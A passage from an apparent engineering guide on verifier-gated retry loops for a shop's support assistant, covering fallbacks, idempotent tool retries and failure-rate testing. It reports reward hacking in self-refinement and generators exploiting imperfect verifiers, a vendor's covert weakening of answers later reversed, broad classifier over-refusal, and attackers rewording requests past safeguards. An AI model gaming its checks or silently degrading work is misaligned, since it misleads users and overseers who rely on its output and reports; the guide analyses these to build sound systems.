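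The scores from a model used as a judge can also drift away from human ratings over repeated revisions. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had GPT-3.5 revise college application essays for five rounds, using scores and advice from a second copy of the model. The judge's scores rose while human ratings levelled off and then fell. Another copy that saw each essay without the earlier versions gave scores close to the human ones. A verifier should therefore judge each draft without seeing the previous attempts or the feedback on them.

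To find out whether feedback causes this problem, the shop needs a separate check whose results neither reach the generator nor decide which drafts go out. Staff labels or a different support model would work. The shop should assign rejected requests at random to a plain retry or a retry with feedback, then compare how many accepted second drafts in each group fail the separate check. Comparing first attempts with later ones is not enough, because hard requests are more common among later attempts.

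In the mixed example, 5.8% of accepted second drafts are wrong after a plain retry. The shop would need about 330 accepted second drafts in each group, or roughly 7,700 customers in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 12%. A failure on the withheld check does not prove that the generator exploited the first one. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for such behaviour, notes that a program that doesn't exploit the tests can also fail hidden ones because it is slow or misses an unusual case. Such errors occur in both groups, so comparing the groups allows for them.

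### Actions with side effects

A rejected draft changes nothing outside the system, so the loop can safely discard it, but retrying a refund can pay the customer twice. This happens if the payment system pays the refund but the confirmation gets lost, so the shop's assistant gets a timeout and orders the refund again.

Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested a safer procedure. After an unclear response, the system waits briefly and checks whether the action has taken effect. It reports success if so and repeats the action if not. If the result is still unclear, it waits and checks again, up to a limit. The check has to cover the whole intended effect, because an invoice record may exist without the right amount.

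Each action also carries an idempotency key, an identifier that lets the receiving service recognise a repeated request and ignore it. The system should create the key once and reuse it for every retry. Then, if a lookup runs too early and misses a change still in progress, the retry won't make the change twice.

The experiment ran in a simulator with an agent based on Gemini Flash-Lite. One task was to activate a customer's account and send a single welcome message, and the other was to record an invoice. The simulator injected timeouts, delayed updates, partly completed actions and conflicts. In half of the 300 runs the agent retried immediately, and in the other half it checked before retrying. At the highest fault level, checking first reduced the share of runs with duplicate actions from 72% to 20% for account activation and from 76% to 20% for invoices. It also raised successful activations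 from 64% to 100%.

The agent that retried immediately was also told to omit idempotency keys, so these figures combine the effects of the lookup and the key. In a separate comparison on account activation, an agent that checked but never retried succeeded in about 80% of runs, with duplicates in 20%. One that checked and then retried if necessary succeeded in about 72%, with duplicates in 28%. Most of the benefit therefore came from checking. For refunds, the shop could reasonably look up the payment and pass anything unresolved to staff instead of retrying automatically.

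### Matching the next move to the rejection

| Reason for the rejection | Next move | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed or cut-off output | Discard it and send the same prompt with random sampling | One draft and one check |
| A wrong statement, although the material has the answer | Send the same prompt without the failed draft | One draft and one check |
| A broken rule that the prompt did not mention | Add the rule and leave out the failed draft | A slightly longer prompt |
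| The material does not contain the answer | Search again and give the new material to both models | A search and two longer prompts |
| The draft does not answer the question | Restate the question and write a new draft | One draft and one check |
| An exact checker names one faulty step in a plan | Pass on that error, if tests show that this beats a plain retry | A longer prompt |
| An error early in a long draft | Go back to before the error and redo everything after it | Part of a draft, plus checks along the way |
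| The same error in several drafts | Try another model once or use the fallback response | The other model's price |
| Staff find that the rejected drafts were right | Correct the verifier or its threshold | New labels and tests |
| A tool call with an unclear result | Look up the outside state, and repeat the action only if it has not happened, with the same key | A lookup and a short wait |
| The outside state remains unclear | Stop and pass the case to a person | Staff time |

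## Choosing the fallback response

When no draft passes, the shop still has to send the customer something. The requests that reach the fallback are mostly difficult. In the mixed example, the generator always fails on 5% of requests, and these make up 83% of the requests still unanswered after two attempts. A fallback that works well on typical requests may do badly on these.

### Six kinds of fallback

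| Fallback | What the customer loses | Added delay | What the shop has to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed message | The whole answer | None | The wording, once |
| Clarifying question | Some time and patience | The customer's reply and another run of the loop | The question, if a model writes it |
| Pre-approved answer | Details specific to their case | Almost none | Whether the answer fits the question |
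| The part of the answer that passed | The rejected part | One check | The shortened answer as a whole |
| Weaker model's answer | Some quality | One draft and one check | Every draft |
| Member of staff | A quick reply | Minutes to days | A sample of replies |

A fixed message is the safest fallback, but it should be worded so that customers don't mistake it for a decision on their request. A customer asking about returning headphones could read "Sorry, we can't help with this return" as a refusal. "I couldn't find a reliable answer, but our returns policy is here and our staff can reply by email" makes clear that only the assistant has failed, and tells the customer where else to get help.

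A clarifying question helps only if the customer knows the missing fact. If someone asks about returning headphones without mentioning whether the box is open, one question is enough. But if the policy doesn't cover the case, no reply from the customer will help. The shop should also limit how many such questions the assistant can ask, because each reply restarts the loop with a full set of attempts.

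Staff can prepare an approved answer in advance, such as a short paragraph with the return limits for unopened, opened and faulty items. The text is reliable until the policy changes. However, the system may choose the wrong answer for a question, such as sending a customer with broken headphones the paragraph about unwanted ones.

Sending only the part that passed works well when a customer has asked several separate questions, but it is riskier within a single answer. For example, a draft might read, "You can return headphones within 30 days. This applies only to unopened boxes." If the verifier wrongly rejects the second sentence and the system deletes it, the remaining sentence implies that opened headphones can be returned too. The verifier therefore has to check the shortened answer as a whole.

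A weaker model may succeed where a stronger one failed if it makes different mistakes, but its error rates have to be measured separately. Staff can handle cases the policy never anticipated, but their time is limited. In the mixed example, 135 of every 1,000 customers go to staff with a cap of one attempt, which takes about 11 hours at five minutes each. With a cap of two, 49 go to staff, which takes about four hours.

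### How a better fallback lowers the cap

The cost rule for the attempt cap compared a right answer, worth 1, with a wrong one, worth −C. Let v be the value of the fallback response on the same scale. Another attempt replaces the fallback with a right answer, which gains 1 − v, or with a wrong one, which loses C + v. It is worthwhile if

right answers released per wrong one > (C + v) / (1 − v)

Suppose a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, so that C is 1. If the fallback is worth nothing, the right side is 1. In the mixed example, the third attempt releases 1.9 right answers per wrong one and the fourth only 0.2, so the best cap is three. If the fallback is worth half a right answer, the right side rises to 3, and the best cap drops to two. The total value per 1,000 customers confirms this:

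| Attempt cap | Fallback worth 0 | Fallback worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 845.0 | 912.5 |
| 2 | 921.0 | **945.5** |
| 3 | **924.6** | 943.2 |
| 4 | 921.7 | 938.1 |

With a cap of two, improving the fallback adds 24.5 points, about seven times what a third attempt adds when the fallback is worth nothing. A team about to raise its cap should therefore consider whether the same effort would improve the fallback.

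A rough estimate of v is often enough to choose the cap. In this example, the best cap is three if v is below 0.30, two if it is between 0.30 and 0.88, and one if it is between 0.88 and about 0.98. Above that, the shop would do better to skip the generator and use the fallback for every request.

The shop must estimate v from the requests that reach the fallback. Suppose a weaker model answers 80% of ordinary requests correctly and none of the hard ones. After two rejections, only 17% of the remaining requests are ordinary, so the weaker model would answer about 14% correctly. If the shop released these answers unchecked, v would be −0.72, much worse than a fixed message worth 0. If the shop checked them with its verifier and replaced the rejected ones with a fixed message, v would be about 0.05, so the weaker model would hardly be worth running.

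### SafeGenChat's verified answers and deliberate non-answers

*SafeGenChat* (Aydin, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2026) describes a chatbot for questions about HIV that falls back on pre-approved answers. Llama-3-8B-Instruct drafts each reply from a prompt that includes the two most similar questions from a verified set, with their answers. The fallback is a rule-based chatbot built on 47 questions and answers published by UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV/AIDS. The design also includes a list of questions that the system should not answer, because they are unsafe, out of scope or likely to lead to harm.

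The draft reaches the user only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The estimated risk of the question is no higher than 0.8.
- The rule-based chatbot has already answered at least 15 questions, which gives the system some reference answers.
- A score that combines the model's confidence, its past record and the risk of the question and draft is above 0.5.
- If a reference answer exists, the draft's similarity to it is above 0.6.

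If any condition fails, the rule-based chatbot replies instead. The system never generates a second Llama draft, so its attempt cap is one. This is reasonable when the fallback is a verified answer and a mistake could damage someone's health. The interface labels each reply with the system that produced it.

The checks are weaker than the overall design. If no reference answer exists, the system treats the draft as correct, so a question nobody has reviewed gets less checking than one with a verified answer. If a reference exists, the test measures similarity in meaning, and two sentences that differ only in a number or a "not" can score as very similar. Aydin and colleagues acknowledge that their confidence measure, which is based on the model's token probabilities, is poorly calibrated for question answering.

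The risk estimate relies on keywords. "Die" marks a question as an unacceptable risk, and "medication" marks it as high risk. A list that contained only "medication" would miss a question about stopping "my pills". Aydin and colleagues call this approach intentionally simple and suggest replacing it with one that accounts for context and intent.

Even verified text can fail as a chatbot reply. One UNAIDS question is whether two people who both have HIV can safely have unprotected sex only with each other. The official answer refers the reader to "the advice given in question 11", which makes sense on a web page but not in a chat. Someone has to rewrite such answers to stand alone.

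Aydin and colleagues also tested whether an automatic harm detector could screen this material, running Granite Guardian, a language model trained to detect harmful content, on all 47 entries. It flagged four, either for the question alone or for the question with its answer. All four came from a trusted source, so the team counted them as errors. With so few entries, the true error rate could be from about 3% to 20%. One flagged entry was the question about unprotected sex, which Granite Guardian classified as harmful and unethical. If a detector like this screened the fallback, people with the most sensitive questions would be the most likely to get no answer.

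The team has not yet tested the chatbot with users or measured how often its released answers are wrong. So far, it is mainly useful as an example of how to combine generated answers, verified answers and deliberate refusals.

### Claude Fable 5's fallback without a retry loop

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, uses a fallback at a much larger scale. It shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to vetted organisations because of its abilities in hacking and biology. Fable 5 adds classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for risky requests and outputs. When they flag something, a less capable model (Claude Opus 4.8 at launch) answers instead.

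Anthropic estimated at launch that these safeguards would affect fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In its early data, more than 95% of sessions had no fallback.

*Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) describes a system with a classifier and a fallback but no retry loop. It warns developers that sending a flagged request to Fable 5 again "just re-refuses", because the flagged content is still in the conversation. Retrying can help when the problem is in one particular draft, but here the problem is usually in the request, which a new draft doesn't change.

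The classifiers can also stop an answer partway through. With automatic fallback, the system keeps the text already sent and Opus 4.8 continues from there. This avoids deleting words the user has already read, but Opus 4.8 has to continue an answer that a classifier just interrupted.

Opus, the fallback model, is deliberately weaker than Fable so that it can help with a flagged request without giving a malicious user Fable's most dangerous abilities. Opus also has its own safety checks, so the fallback can fail too. If Opus also blocks the request, the user can edit the message and try again, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Users can turn off automatic switching, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation.

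Anthropic called an answer from Opus "a far better experience" than a refusal, and independent results support this. In tests by the evaluation company Vals AI on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5's accuracy was 93.2% when Opus answered the refused questions and 55.6% when every refusal counted as a failure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter The Batch, reports these results.

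The fallback still lowers performance on harder work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that on Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%. Fable 5 fell back to Opus in 20.9% of its trials. If Fable and Mythos did equally well on the trials without a fallback, the fallback lowered the score on the rest by about 18 percentage points.

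Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) said this classifier would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

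Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so biology users had a harder time from the start. On August 7, it announced a new biology classifier that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says users should see far fewer fallbacks on everyday questions, such as what a lab result means. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, which is now Opus 5.

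Anthropic has since extended the design to other models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, Opus 5.5 falls back to Opus 5 for risky biology requests and to Opus 4.8 for risky cybersecurity requests. Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning are refused without a fallback.

### Silent and visible fallbacks

At launch, one of Fable 5's safeguards deliberately weakened answers to requests about developing frontier language models, such as building training infrastructure, without telling the user. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original system card, which listed three possible methods for weakening answers: changing the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity, and making small trained changes to the model. Anthropic wanted to avoid speeding up other developers who might build equally risky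 systems with weaker safeguards.

Anthropic estimated that the policy would affect about 0.03% of traffic, but many researchers objected strongly. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports criticism from people who often disagree about AI policy. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that it would increase the imbalance of power, because Anthropic could still use its best model for the research it was hindering elsewhere.

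Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, made a narrower objection in Interconnects. He found the visible fallbacks for biology and cybersecurity frustrating but consistent, and within Anthropic's rights. He objected to the silent fallback because it meant users could no longer trust the model in their own field.

Anthropic soon reversed the policy and said flagged requests of this kind would go to Opus 4.8 with a notice, like the others. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces the company's reasons for both choices. People can probe a visible safeguard to find what gets past it, so making it robust enough takes time. Anthropic had chosen an invisible one so that it could target requests more narrowly, release the model sooner and flag very few harmless requests. It now said that this was "the wrong tradeoff" and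 that users should be able to see which safeguards apply and why.

Goldman quotes Anthropic's warning that, after the change, the classifiers might flag more harmless requests while the company refined the new version. Willison welcomed the notice but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of restriction altogether.

Hiding blocks does make probing harder, because an attacker who sees every block can keep rewording a request until one version gets through. But the small share of affected traffic understates the harm to honest users. Someone who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the question was hard, the prompt was bad or a safeguard had weakened the answer. A developer with a retry loop would be even worse off, because their verifier might reject one weakened draft after another, and the generator would look less accurate in the logs than it is.

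Even a visible fallback can be hard to detect in automated use. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that professional testers couldn't easily tell which model had answered. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded switches between models in a separate log instead of in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to tell Fable's work from Opus's. Flagged requests sent through the API failed unless the tester had set up a fallback.

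Developers face a similar problem because, after a fallback, later turns in the same conversation may go directly to Opus with no marker at the point of the switch. Bricken and colleagues recommend checking the usage record, which lists each model that worked on a reply. They also warn that features such as retry buttons often build their own requests and may leave out the fallback setting, so the user gets a refusal instead.

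The shop has little reason to hide its fallbacks. It can tell customers when a simpler system or a staff member is answering, and record this in its logs. If it suspects fraud, it can still say that staff will handle the refund without revealing which rule the request triggered.

### Who bears the burden

An average fallback rate of 5% could mean that every user sees an occasional fallback, or that one user in twenty sees one every time. Fable 5 was closer to the second case. CovertSwarm's *Claude Fable 5*, a commentary by a company that sells security testing, points out that "that 5% is the job" for anyone in security work, while a general office worker would hardly notice it.

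Refusals were also concentrated by subject in the test results. Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that counting refusals as failures lowered Fable 5's overall score on the Vals Index only from 75.1% to 74.9%, but moved it from second place to 94th on GPQA Diamond.

One flagged message can also affect later answers. According to Anthropic, the conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back, and the original message may then trigger another fallback. The classifiers check files, search results and stored memories as well as the latest message, so text the user never typed may trigger a fallback. For some refused requests in biology and model development, Anthropic charges for both the refused request and the fallback answer.

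The shop's averages can hide the same problem. With a cap of two attempts, 4.9% of customers in the mixed example get the fallback, but the rate is 0.9% for ordinary requests and 81% for hard ones. If the hard requests came mostly from customers who write in a second language or own an unusual product, those customers would rarely get an answer from the assistant. A better fallback for that group would help more than a small improvement for everyone.

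### The case for and against wide safety margins

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls these the safety margin. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

Classifiers make mistakes, and a stricter boundary misses fewer dangerous requests. Many methods of bypassing a classifier shift the boundary only slightly, so with a wide margin, such a bypass may reach only harmless requests. A wide margin also allowed Anthropic to release Fable 5 earlier. Anthropic estimated that waiting for a more precise biology classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months for all users, including those with no interest in biology.

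A good fallback strengthens this case, because it reduces what harmless users lose. Let h be the chance that a request is harmful, D the damage from answering a harmful request, and v the value of the fallback to a harmless user, with a full answer again worth 1. If the fallback gives a harmful user no useful help, blocking is worthwhile when

h × D > (1 − h) × (1 − v)

If D is 10,000 and the fallback is worth nothing, it makes sense to block requests with at least a one in 10,000 chance of being harmful. If the fallback is worth 0.9, the threshold falls to about one in 100,000. D could be far higher if the possible harm involves a biological weapon.

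However, v varies between users. Opus may be almost as useful as Fable to someone who wants to understand a blood test, but much less useful to someone designing a drug. Specialists therefore lose the most from the margin, and their work may also bring the largest benefits. Anthropic considers biology and medicine the greatest opportunity for AI to do good, but says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research.

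A wide margin also does little good if people can get the same help elsewhere. The export controls followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to find several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. When Anthropic tested other models, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities and every model could write the same demonstration, so D in the formula is close to zero in this case.

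Anthropic's new classifier blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupted ordinary coding more often. The tradeoff may still have been sensible, because a margin is meant to stop a bypass before it reaches anything worse. Anthropic also had a strong reason to satisfy the government, since neither model was available at the time.

The August update suggests that much of the original biology margin was avoidable. Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, consulted experts, created new training data and retrained the classifier. The 85% drop in fallbacks came mostly from drawing finer distinctions between harmless and risky questions. Anthropic said that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use research requests, but it didn't publish how many the classifier missed, so outsiders can't judge how much safety was lost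 by narrowing the margin.

Another way to reduce the burden is to set different limits for different users. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the current general-access model keeps strong safeguards in both fields, but organisations doing beneficial security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos. This helps a verified laboratory but not an independent researcher who has no organisation to apply through.

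The shop can vary its margin by topic. It could send any uncertain answer about a large refund to staff, because a false promise would be expensive and staff can resolve the case. For opening hours, it could use a looser threshold and a pre-approved answer.

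## Testing the whole loop and monitoring it in use

A retry loop can release more wrong answers than expected even after a team has measured the verifier, calculated the retry cap and chosen a fallback separately, partly because the verifier may behave differently inside the loop. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) reports that model verifiers become more lenient when their context includes an earlier round of checking and repair. With Qwen3.6-27B, this happened under all five tested wordings of the checking request.

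Software faults can also let drafts through. *Trace2Policy* (2026) describes a system that makes decisions about shipping documents. In one test run, every call to the language model failed with a server error, and the software recorded those cases as "default-pass". A support loop with this fault would release unchecked drafts whenever the verifier was down.

### Labelling released answers by attempt

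The shop should test the whole loop on recent real requests, with the same prompts, limits and fallback it uses for customers. Staff then label the released answers without seeing the attempt number, which the software records separately.

Rykhtik (2026), in *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models*, audited a small loop in this way, using strict hidden tests instead of human labels. Two models each wrote programs for 72 tasks, and simple public checks served as the verifier. After a rejection, the model made two separate retries, one from the original prompt and one with the failed program and the reason it failed.

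| | Ornith 1.5 9B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|
| First drafts accepted | 54 of 72 | 49 of 72 |
| Wrong among those | 17 (31%) | 9 (18%) |
| Retries accepted | 15 of 36 | 13 of 46 |
| Wrong among those | 8 (53%) | 2 (15%) |

Ornith's accepted retries were wrong more often than its accepted first drafts, but Gemma's were not, and there were too few cases to tell whether accepted retries are generally less reliable. The audit found that the verifier rejected no correct programs but accepted some wrong first drafts, which the loop then never retried. Even if every retry had succeeded, the share of tasks solved would have risen only to 76% for Ornith and 88% for Gemma. The prompts for 16 of the 40 Python problems contained no runnable examples, so for those problems the verifier checked only that the program loaded and contained the requested function.

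A random sample of released answers will include very few from late attempts. In the mixed-difficulty example with a cap of four, a sample of 300 would contain about four answers from the third attempt and one from the fourth, although most answers accepted on the fourth attempt are wrong. The shop should label extra answers from late attempts, then weight the results by each attempt's share of released answers in real use. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends the same for any rare kind of defect. Without the weighting, a sample with equal numbers from all four attempts would give an error rate of 31%, when the true figure is 2.3%.

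### How many clean trials a low failure rate needs

If a loop fails at a rate r, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives the highest rate that is still plausible after n clean trials:

upper limit on the failure rate ≈ 3/n, with 95% confidence

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. To show that at most one released answer in 10,000 is wrong, the shop needs about 30,000 labelled answers with no errors. If one of the labelled answers is wrong, it needs about 47,000.

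A loop that only just meets its target will usually fail such a test. The shop's stricter threshold gave a released error share of 0.095%, against a target of 0.1%. Showing that the share is below the target takes 3,000 answers without an error, which a loop with a share of 0.095% would achieve only about 6% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing, the loop would need a true error share of about one-thirteenth of the target.

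The trials must also be independent, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback state in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. Running 300 questions 100 times each gives 30,000 answers, but if each question either always fails or never fails, the test has covered only 300 cases. The limit is then 1%, not 0.01%.

Labelling errors matter more as failures become rarer. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) warns that when models score about 95% on a benchmark, their remaining mistakes can be hard to tell apart from errors in its labels. If staff wrongly mark one right answer in 1,000 as wrong, 30,000 answers will produce about 30 false alarms, so someone should review every reported failure. Wrong answers that staff mark as right are harder to find, but the shop can mix known wrong answers into the labelling queue and measure how many staff miss.

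### The five-nines study

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) looked for a more efficient way to measure rare failures. "Five nines" means 99.999% accuracy, or one failure in 100,000. The team turned nine school maths problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, which gave about 100,000 versions of each. They tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, gpt-oss-20b with low reasoning effort, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and took a majority vote over 4 to 24 samples as the final answer to each problem.

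Failures clustered around particular values. In a problem about juggling balls, 82% of gpt-oss's failures involved the fraction 2/7. In a problem about mixing sugar and water, 86% of Qwen's failures occurred when the ratio contained one cup of water, because the model often made an unnecessary unit conversion.

The method uses these clusters to find more failures with fewer samples:

1. Draw versions of the problem at random and record which ones the model gets wrong.
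2. Make the values that appear in failures more likely, draw again, and repeat for ten rounds.
3. Draw the final sample mostly from the adjusted distribution, with some versions still drawn uniformly so that none is excluded.
4. Weight each failure to correct for how often its version was likely to appear.

If P is a version's original probability and Q its adjusted one, then

estimated failure rate = average of (1 for a failure or 0 for a success) × P/Q

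A failure on a version that is 50 times as likely as before therefore counts as one-fiftieth of a failure.

This method needed 156 times fewer trials than uniform sampling to get equally precise results for Gemini on one template with votes over 16 samples. With votes over four samples on the same template, it saved almost no trials. No other combination of model, template and number of votes reduced the number of trials by more than a factor of about 17, and many reduced it by less than a factor of two.

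The results still showed differences between models that ordinary benchmarks would not distinguish. On one template, with 16 votes, the failure rate was 0.025% for gpt-oss, 0.033% for Gemini and 0.061% for Qwen. The lowest rate Kim and colleagues could estimate from observed failures was 0.017%, 17 times the five-nines level. For combinations with no failures, they give an upper limit of 0.00053%, based on a million trials. But those trials reused stored answers to about 100,000 problems, so they provide less evidence than a million fresh answers would.

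The team tested only small models, without a separate verifier, and expects the method to help less when errors are scattered or when the model answers only once. The shop can still borrow the idea by writing a template such as "I bought [product] [number] days ago and [have or haven't] opened it. Can I return it?" Ordinary code can compute the right answer from the policy, so the shop can run thousands of versions through the loop without labelling them by hand. If wrong answers cluster around purchases made 15 days ago, for example, the shop has found a fault to fix. To estimate the overall error rate, it would also need to know how often real customers ask each version.

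### Probabilities too low to sample

Some research tries to estimate the rate of failures so rare that ordinary sampling would probably never find one. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* tested methods for doing this on models with one to four layers. Each method could use only about 65,000 runs of the model to estimate how often it would choose a particular token. The true probabilities were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

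One group of methods searches for inputs that trigger the token and then corrects for the search, much as the five-nines study does. The other group fits a distribution to the model's internal activity and extrapolates to rare cases, without needing to find an input that triggers the token. The search methods were more accurate.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) later divided the rare event into a series of more common steps and multiplied their probabilities. Their method often did better when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. An older method that tends to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily, as they might be in a safety audit. Both studies used tiny models and single tokens, so a shop can't yet apply these methods to whole replies.

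*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses small evaluations to forecast how risks grow when a model answers many more queries. The forecasts assume that the test queries resemble future ones, so a new product or a new kind of attack could make them wrong.

### What to log

| Signal | What a change can mean |
|---|---|
| Pass rate at each attempt | A fall suggests harder requests, worse drafts or a stricter verifier; a rise suggests the opposite |
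| Fallback rate by topic | A jump in one topic may point to a missing or outdated policy page |
| Reason for each fallback | Timeouts need an engineer; repeated rejections need someone who knows the policy and the verifier |
| Audited wrong acceptances, by attempt | A rise means that more of the released answers are wrong |
| Audited wrong rejections | A rise means that the verifier is blocking more good drafts |
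| Delay for the slowest 1% of requests | A rise suggests more retries or an overloaded server |
| Repeated questions from one customer | A rise suggests that answers or fallbacks aren't solving the problem |

The audited figures need human labels. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which describes a safety filter for AI agents, warns that the shares of items allowed and blocked are not error rates. Jarmak points out that reviewing only flagged work misses errors that passed every automatic check, so the audit should include ordinary accepted answers as well as suspicious ones.

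Recording the reason for each fallback helps the right person fix the underlying problem. The assistant in *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) separates infrastructure failures, such as timeouts, from policy failures, such as having no permitted action, because different teams handle them.

Average delay can hide long waits. If each attempt takes three seconds, customers in the mixed example with a cap of four wait 3.7 seconds on average, but nearly 4% wait 12 seconds. Heavy traffic can delay the slowest checks first. In a load test of Persona Guardrail, 90% of checks stayed within the 100-millisecond target at every load tested, but at 30 requests per second the slowest 1% took longer.

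### When fallbacks fall and errors rise

Suppose the shop's fallback rate drops over a month. This looks like an improvement, but the audit shows that more released answers are wrong. Someone may have raised the attempt cap, or an update may have made the verifier more lenient. Here is what each would do in the mixed example, starting from a cap of two:

| | Before | Cap raised to four | Verifier accepts 20% of wrong drafts instead of 10% |
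|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback rate | 4.9% | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| Released error share | 1.6% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| First drafts accepted | 86.5% | 86.5% | 87.5% |
| Wrong among accepted first drafts | 1.2% | 1.2% | 2.3% |

First-attempt errors distinguish the two causes, because a lenient verifier nearly doubles them and a higher cap doesn't affect them. Detecting that rise would take about 2,100 labelled answers released on the first attempt from each period. It is much quicker to rerun the verifier on about 200 saved drafts that staff have already marked wrong. If the verifier used to accept 20 of them and now accepts 40, it has changed.

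If it still accepts about 20, the shop should check the cap and then test the verifier on freshly labelled drafts from the current generator. A change in customers' questions could also be the cause, so the shop should compare results within each topic.

The remedy depends on the cause. The shop can lower a cap that is too high or reset the threshold of a lenient verifier. If the generator now makes mistakes that the verifier can't recognise, the shop may need to use a different check or go back to the previous generator.

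### Rules for running the loop

A verifier that times out has neither accepted nor rejected the draft. Jarmak recommends recording the result as "indeterminate" and repeating the check on the same draft. In their theorem-proving experiments, Li and Li repeated a failed check up to three times and then counted the attempt as unsuccessful. Later prompts included the error message as feedback, which a support loop should prevent. If the shop's verifier stays unavailable, the customer should get a fallback that doesn't depend on it.

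The software should repeat a check only when the first attempt returned no verdict. If a single check passes 10% of wrong drafts, rerunning every rejection once would raise that to 19%, assuming the two checks are independent. A verdict applies only to the exact text checked, so any later edit needs a new check.

Each request needs a total limit on time and cost as well as an attempt cap. With a cap of four, the loop makes up to eight calls, one draft and one check per attempt. If the software allows each call up to three tries, the maximum rises to 24. With a ten-second timeout on each try, a customer could wait four minutes. Before starting another attempt, the loop should confirm that enough time remains for both a draft and a check, and use the fallback if not.

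Customers can get around a per-request cap by asking again. A hard request in the mixed example has a 19% chance of a wrong answer with a cap of two. If the customer submits it three times, the chance of at least one wrong answer rises to 47%. Someone who wants a refund may also keep asking after a correct refusal until the assistant says yes. The shop should count attempts by customer and topic over a day or so, and send repeated cases to staff.

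The shop should measure the loop again after any change to the generator, the verifier, their prompts or the source documents. If it extends the return period for opened items from 14 days to 21, for example, the answer "three weeks is too late" becomes wrong, and the shop must also correct its saved labels and pre-approved answers. Providers can also change a model without announcing it. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of labelled examples and rerunning it after every known change and on a schedule.

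### Training on the verifier's verdicts

Training the model on accepted drafts can make the old estimate of f, the share of wrong drafts that the verifier accepts, far too low. Stroebl and colleagues warn that a model trained with an imperfect verifier may learn to exploit the verifier's weaknesses. Accepted drafts are still tempting as training data because the loop already produces them.

The estimate can become invalid even if the generator learns no new ways to get wrong drafts accepted. Suppose 10% of the shop's drafts are wrong, and the verifier always accepts one-tenth of these and rejects the rest. Training then removes 80% of the wrong drafts that the verifier rejects, but none of those it accepts. Only 2.8% of drafts are now wrong, but the verifier accepts 36% of them. Using the old f of 10%, the shop would calculate a released error share of 0.3%. The true share is 1.1%, almost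 the same as before training.

Stronger training can make the answers worse. Jarmak cites a 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues in which a model's score from a learned judge kept rising under training, while a separate measure of quality rose and then fell. Choosing prompts by how many drafts pass can have a similar effect, even without training. After either change, the shop needs to measure f again on new drafts, using human labels that weren't used to train the model or choose the prompt.

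### A checklist for judging a finished system

| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| What counts as a right answer? | Written rules, with examples of borderline cases |
| How often does the verifier accept wrong drafts? | Labelled mistakes from the current generator, with the sample size and confidence interval |
| How many released answers are wrong? | Human labels from the complete loop, broken down by attempt and topic |
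| Does the test support the claimed failure rate? | The number of independent trials; with no failures, at least three divided by the claimed rate |
| Why did the team choose this attempt cap? | Measured results for later attempts and a stated cost for a wrong answer |
| How good is the fallback? | A test on requests that actually reached it |
| What happens if the verifier stops working? | A demonstration with the verifier switched off |
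| How long can a customer wait, and how much can one request cost? | Total limits that include every internal retry |
| Can a customer get more attempts by asking again? | A count of attempts across requests |
| Are the measurements still valid? | The date of the last test and every later change to the models, prompts or documents |
| Did the verifier's verdicts influence the generator? | New error estimates made after any such training or prompt selection |
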